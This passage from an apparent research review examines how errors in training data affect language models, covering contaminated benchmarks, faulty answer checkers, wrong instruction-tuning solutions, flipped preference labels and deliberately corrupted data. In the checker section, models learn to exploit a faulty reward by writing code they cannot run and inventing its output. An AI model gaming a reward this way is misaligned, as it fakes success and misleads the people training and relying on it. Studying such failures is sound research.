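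This research relies too heavily on Qwen. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a model, 44 used Qwen. When given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the rest from memory for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Almost any reward can seem to work on a benchmark the model has already seen, because training may only be drawing out what the model memorized. Zhu and Kang partly avoided this problem by including competitions held after their model's release.

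### Checkers that accept wrong work

A faulty checker can do more damage than expected from any of these rates if the model learns to exploit it. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, trained models to add decimal numbers, introducing one deliberate fault into the checker at a time. When the checker rejected right answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and eventually caught up with models trained using a faultless checker.

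Accepting wrong answers had lasting effects. A checker that accepted near misses was soon accepting almost every attempt, so the models stopped improving. Accuracy was 85.6% with clean training, but it leveled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when it accepted any answer containing "python". Adding "Certainly" doesn't change the arithmetic in an answer, but to use "python", the model started writing code that it could not run and inventing the output.

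Egashira and colleagues found that the error rate at the start of training did not predict these outcomes. A rare fault can become more frequent during training as the model learns to trigger it. The harm depends on how often the model produces the trigger by chance and how much the trigger raises an answer's score.

Natural faults have sometimes been much less harmful. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examines the original tests for MBPP, the set of Python problems that Plesner and colleagues used. These tests accepted 15.3% of the untrained model's programs that a stricter set of tests rejected, although only about half of those programs were wrong. The weak tests inflated the reward during training by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2 points. The share of wrongly accepted programs did not grow over 800 training steps, so the model had apparently not found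 a way to exploit the tests.

Naturally occurring rejections of right answers lowered scores modestly. The TinyV study also trained a model with these wrong rejections corrected. Its average score was 54.5, compared with 51.8 for the model trained with the original checker.

### Wrong solutions in instruction tuning

Wrong solutions in instruction-tuning data have done surprisingly little harm in mathematics, even though the model learns to imitate the recorded answers.

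In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 problems. A program sorted the solutions by final answer into 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong, and the researchers trained models on each group separately. On mathematics benchmarks, the models trained only on wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained only on right ones, and 94.7% of their improvement over the untrained models. On science, general knowledge and coding, the two sets of trained models differed by about one point on average.

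After training on wrong solutions, Qwen3-4B-Base solved 34.6% of those same problems correctly, up from about 13%, so it had not simply memorized the wrong answers. Training on correct solutions brought it to 36.4%. Yu and colleagues conclude that the models were mainly learning how to work through a problem, by breaking it into steps and sustaining a long argument. Most of a wrong solution can still demonstrate this, even if one arithmetic slip makes the final answer wrong.

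Some of the solutions marked wrong were probably right, as in the earlier RLVR work, which would make wrong solutions look more useful than they are. This is unlikely to explain the whole result, because rule-based checkers usually reject only a small minority of right answers, and more than half of the solutions here were rejected.

Other experiments had mixed results from filtering by correctness. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 53.5% after training on a weaker model's correct solutions, 50.3% after training on its wrong ones and 50.0% after training on all of them. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), training on all 1,000 solutions gave 50.0% on AIME 2025, while training on only the 421 with correct answers gave 43.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30. The filter also removed most of the very long solutions, which tend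 to come from the hardest problems, so the two training sets differed in more than their error rates.

Model-written solutions also tend to resemble what the trained model would produce itself, which may make them easier to learn from. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that model-written solutions with wrong answers can train a model better than correct ones written by people. This makes it less surprising that the third OpenThoughts dataset omits answer verification.

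Training data can also be poor even when the final answers are correct. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares solutions that the same model wrote to the same problems with and without seeing the answer first, using the same correctness filter. When the model saw the answer first, it reasoned backward from it, and training on those solutions sharply lowered accuracy. A filter that checks only the final answer would keep both kinds of solution.

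Benchmark scores can miss this sort of damage too. *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) compares a medical model before and after training on another model's reasoning. On 784 questions that both versions answered correctly, the share of clearly judged steps that were wrong rose from 22.1% to 37.5%.

The form of a training answer seems to matter more than its correctness when the model already has the knowledge it needs and is tested only on its final answer. Answers in general instruction data are often little more than a fact, and when such an answer is wrong, it contains no sound reasoning for the model to imitate.

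Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-Tuning Data Contamination*, tested the effect of contaminated fine-tuning data on 23 models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters. They took 11,265 cleaned items, mostly from the AlpaGasus selection of Alpaca, and corrupted 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the answers.

The type of corruption mattered more than the amount. Reversing the letters in a quarter of the answers brought accuracy close to zero, and reversing the word order brought it to about 45%. When a quarter of the answers belonged to other questions, accuracy was still around 80%, and it fell to zero only as mismatched answers came to dominate the dataset. Answers written to contradict the request were more damaging, and accuracy was about 25% at high levels of corruption. More capable models learned this pattern more readily.

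Mismatched answers give the model little to generalize from because each is wrong in a different way, whereas contradicting the request is a single pattern that the model can apply to any request. Scaria and colleagues did not test error rates below 25%, so their results are weak evidence about a dataset with as few errors as Alpaca.

### Wrong labels in preference data

Random mistakes in preference labels also weaken the signal without reversing it. If every careful judge would prefer answer A but a share e of labels are flipped at random, a reward model learns to prefer A with probability 1 − e. In the Bradley–Terry formula, the lead in score that produces this probability is

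r_A − r_B = ln((1 − e) / e)

Answer A leads by 2.2 points when the error rate is 10%, but by only 0.85 points when it is 30%.

Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, saw this pattern when they flipped labels in HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of votes from a public chatbot comparison site. As they flipped more labels, the reward models' probabilities moved toward 50%. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy, so the researchers overstate the models' robustness when they describe accuracy as unaffected until 30–40% of the labels are flipped.

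Even a figure like 79% of the original accuracy understates the loss, because guessing gets half the pairs right. A reward model that fell that far from 70% accuracy would be at about 55%, and would have lost about three-quarters of its advantage over guessing. The worst result was for a 7-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. Shen and colleagues suggest that HH-RLHF may have had more wrong labels to begin with, which would mean it could tolerate fewer added errors. If 20% of its labels were already wrong, flipping a random 30% of all its labels would bring the total wrong to 38%.

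These experiments add errors to existing data. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, instead compared 13 ways of cleaning four preference datasets. They trained Llama 3 8B on each cleaned version using DPO, and a separate reward model scored the trained models' answers. The table shows two ways of finding suspicious pairs, each followed by either removing the pair or reversing its label.

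| Treatment | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| GPT-4o objects, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| GPT-4o objects, reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |
| Most of six reward models object, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Most of six reward models object, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

Removing the pairs whose labels conflicted with most of the reward models' scores improved the score on all four datasets. Reversing those labels helped only on HH-RLHF, where Xu and colleagues had also seen a gain from reversing labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, reversing them cut the score in half. Yeh and Li read 50 of the suspicious pairs from HelpSteer2 and found that many had a poor request, such as a bare greeting or a vague question, which reversing the label can't fix. Other suspicious pairs had correct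 labels, which the reversal made wrong.

The scores and the votes that chose the pairs both come from reward models, so the cleaned data may partly reflect preferences that such models share. GPT-4o also rated the answers of the model trained on the voted-clean data as at least as good as the original's in 65–77% of cases. Ties count in favor of the model trained on the cleaned data, so a figure somewhat above 50% would not by itself show an improvement.

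Yeh and Li put the best removal rate between 20% and 30%. This rate doesn't measure how much of the data is wrong, and it varied in their own tests. For one method, which removes the pairs with the smallest difference in reward, the rate that gave the highest average score ranged from 10% on UltraFeedback to 40% on HelpSteer2. Song and colleagues' far smaller repair of HH-RLHF barely changed accuracy.

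### Deliberately wrong data

Some datasets have natural error rates within the range where one study reported wider misbehavior. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples from coding, finance, health or law, with 10% to 90% of the answers deliberately wrong. They write in their discussion that dangerous and misaligned answers became about ten times as common with only 10–25% wrong data. In their results, however, they call the effects at those levels insignificant and describe noticeable moral misalignment only above 75%, so the evidence for the lower threshold is weak. Alpaca's error rate of about 11% and the 15% for the re-answered NuminaMath problems fall within the 10–25% range, but those errors are different in kind. Planted bad advice on money or health is harmful in every example, so a model can learn a general habit of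 giving harmful answers. Accidental errors such as a miscalculated average or a bird identified from a missing picture share no such pattern. They most resemble planted errors when they are consistent, as when a developer treats the "less harmful" answers in HH-RLHF as safe and trains a model on thousands of harmful replies.
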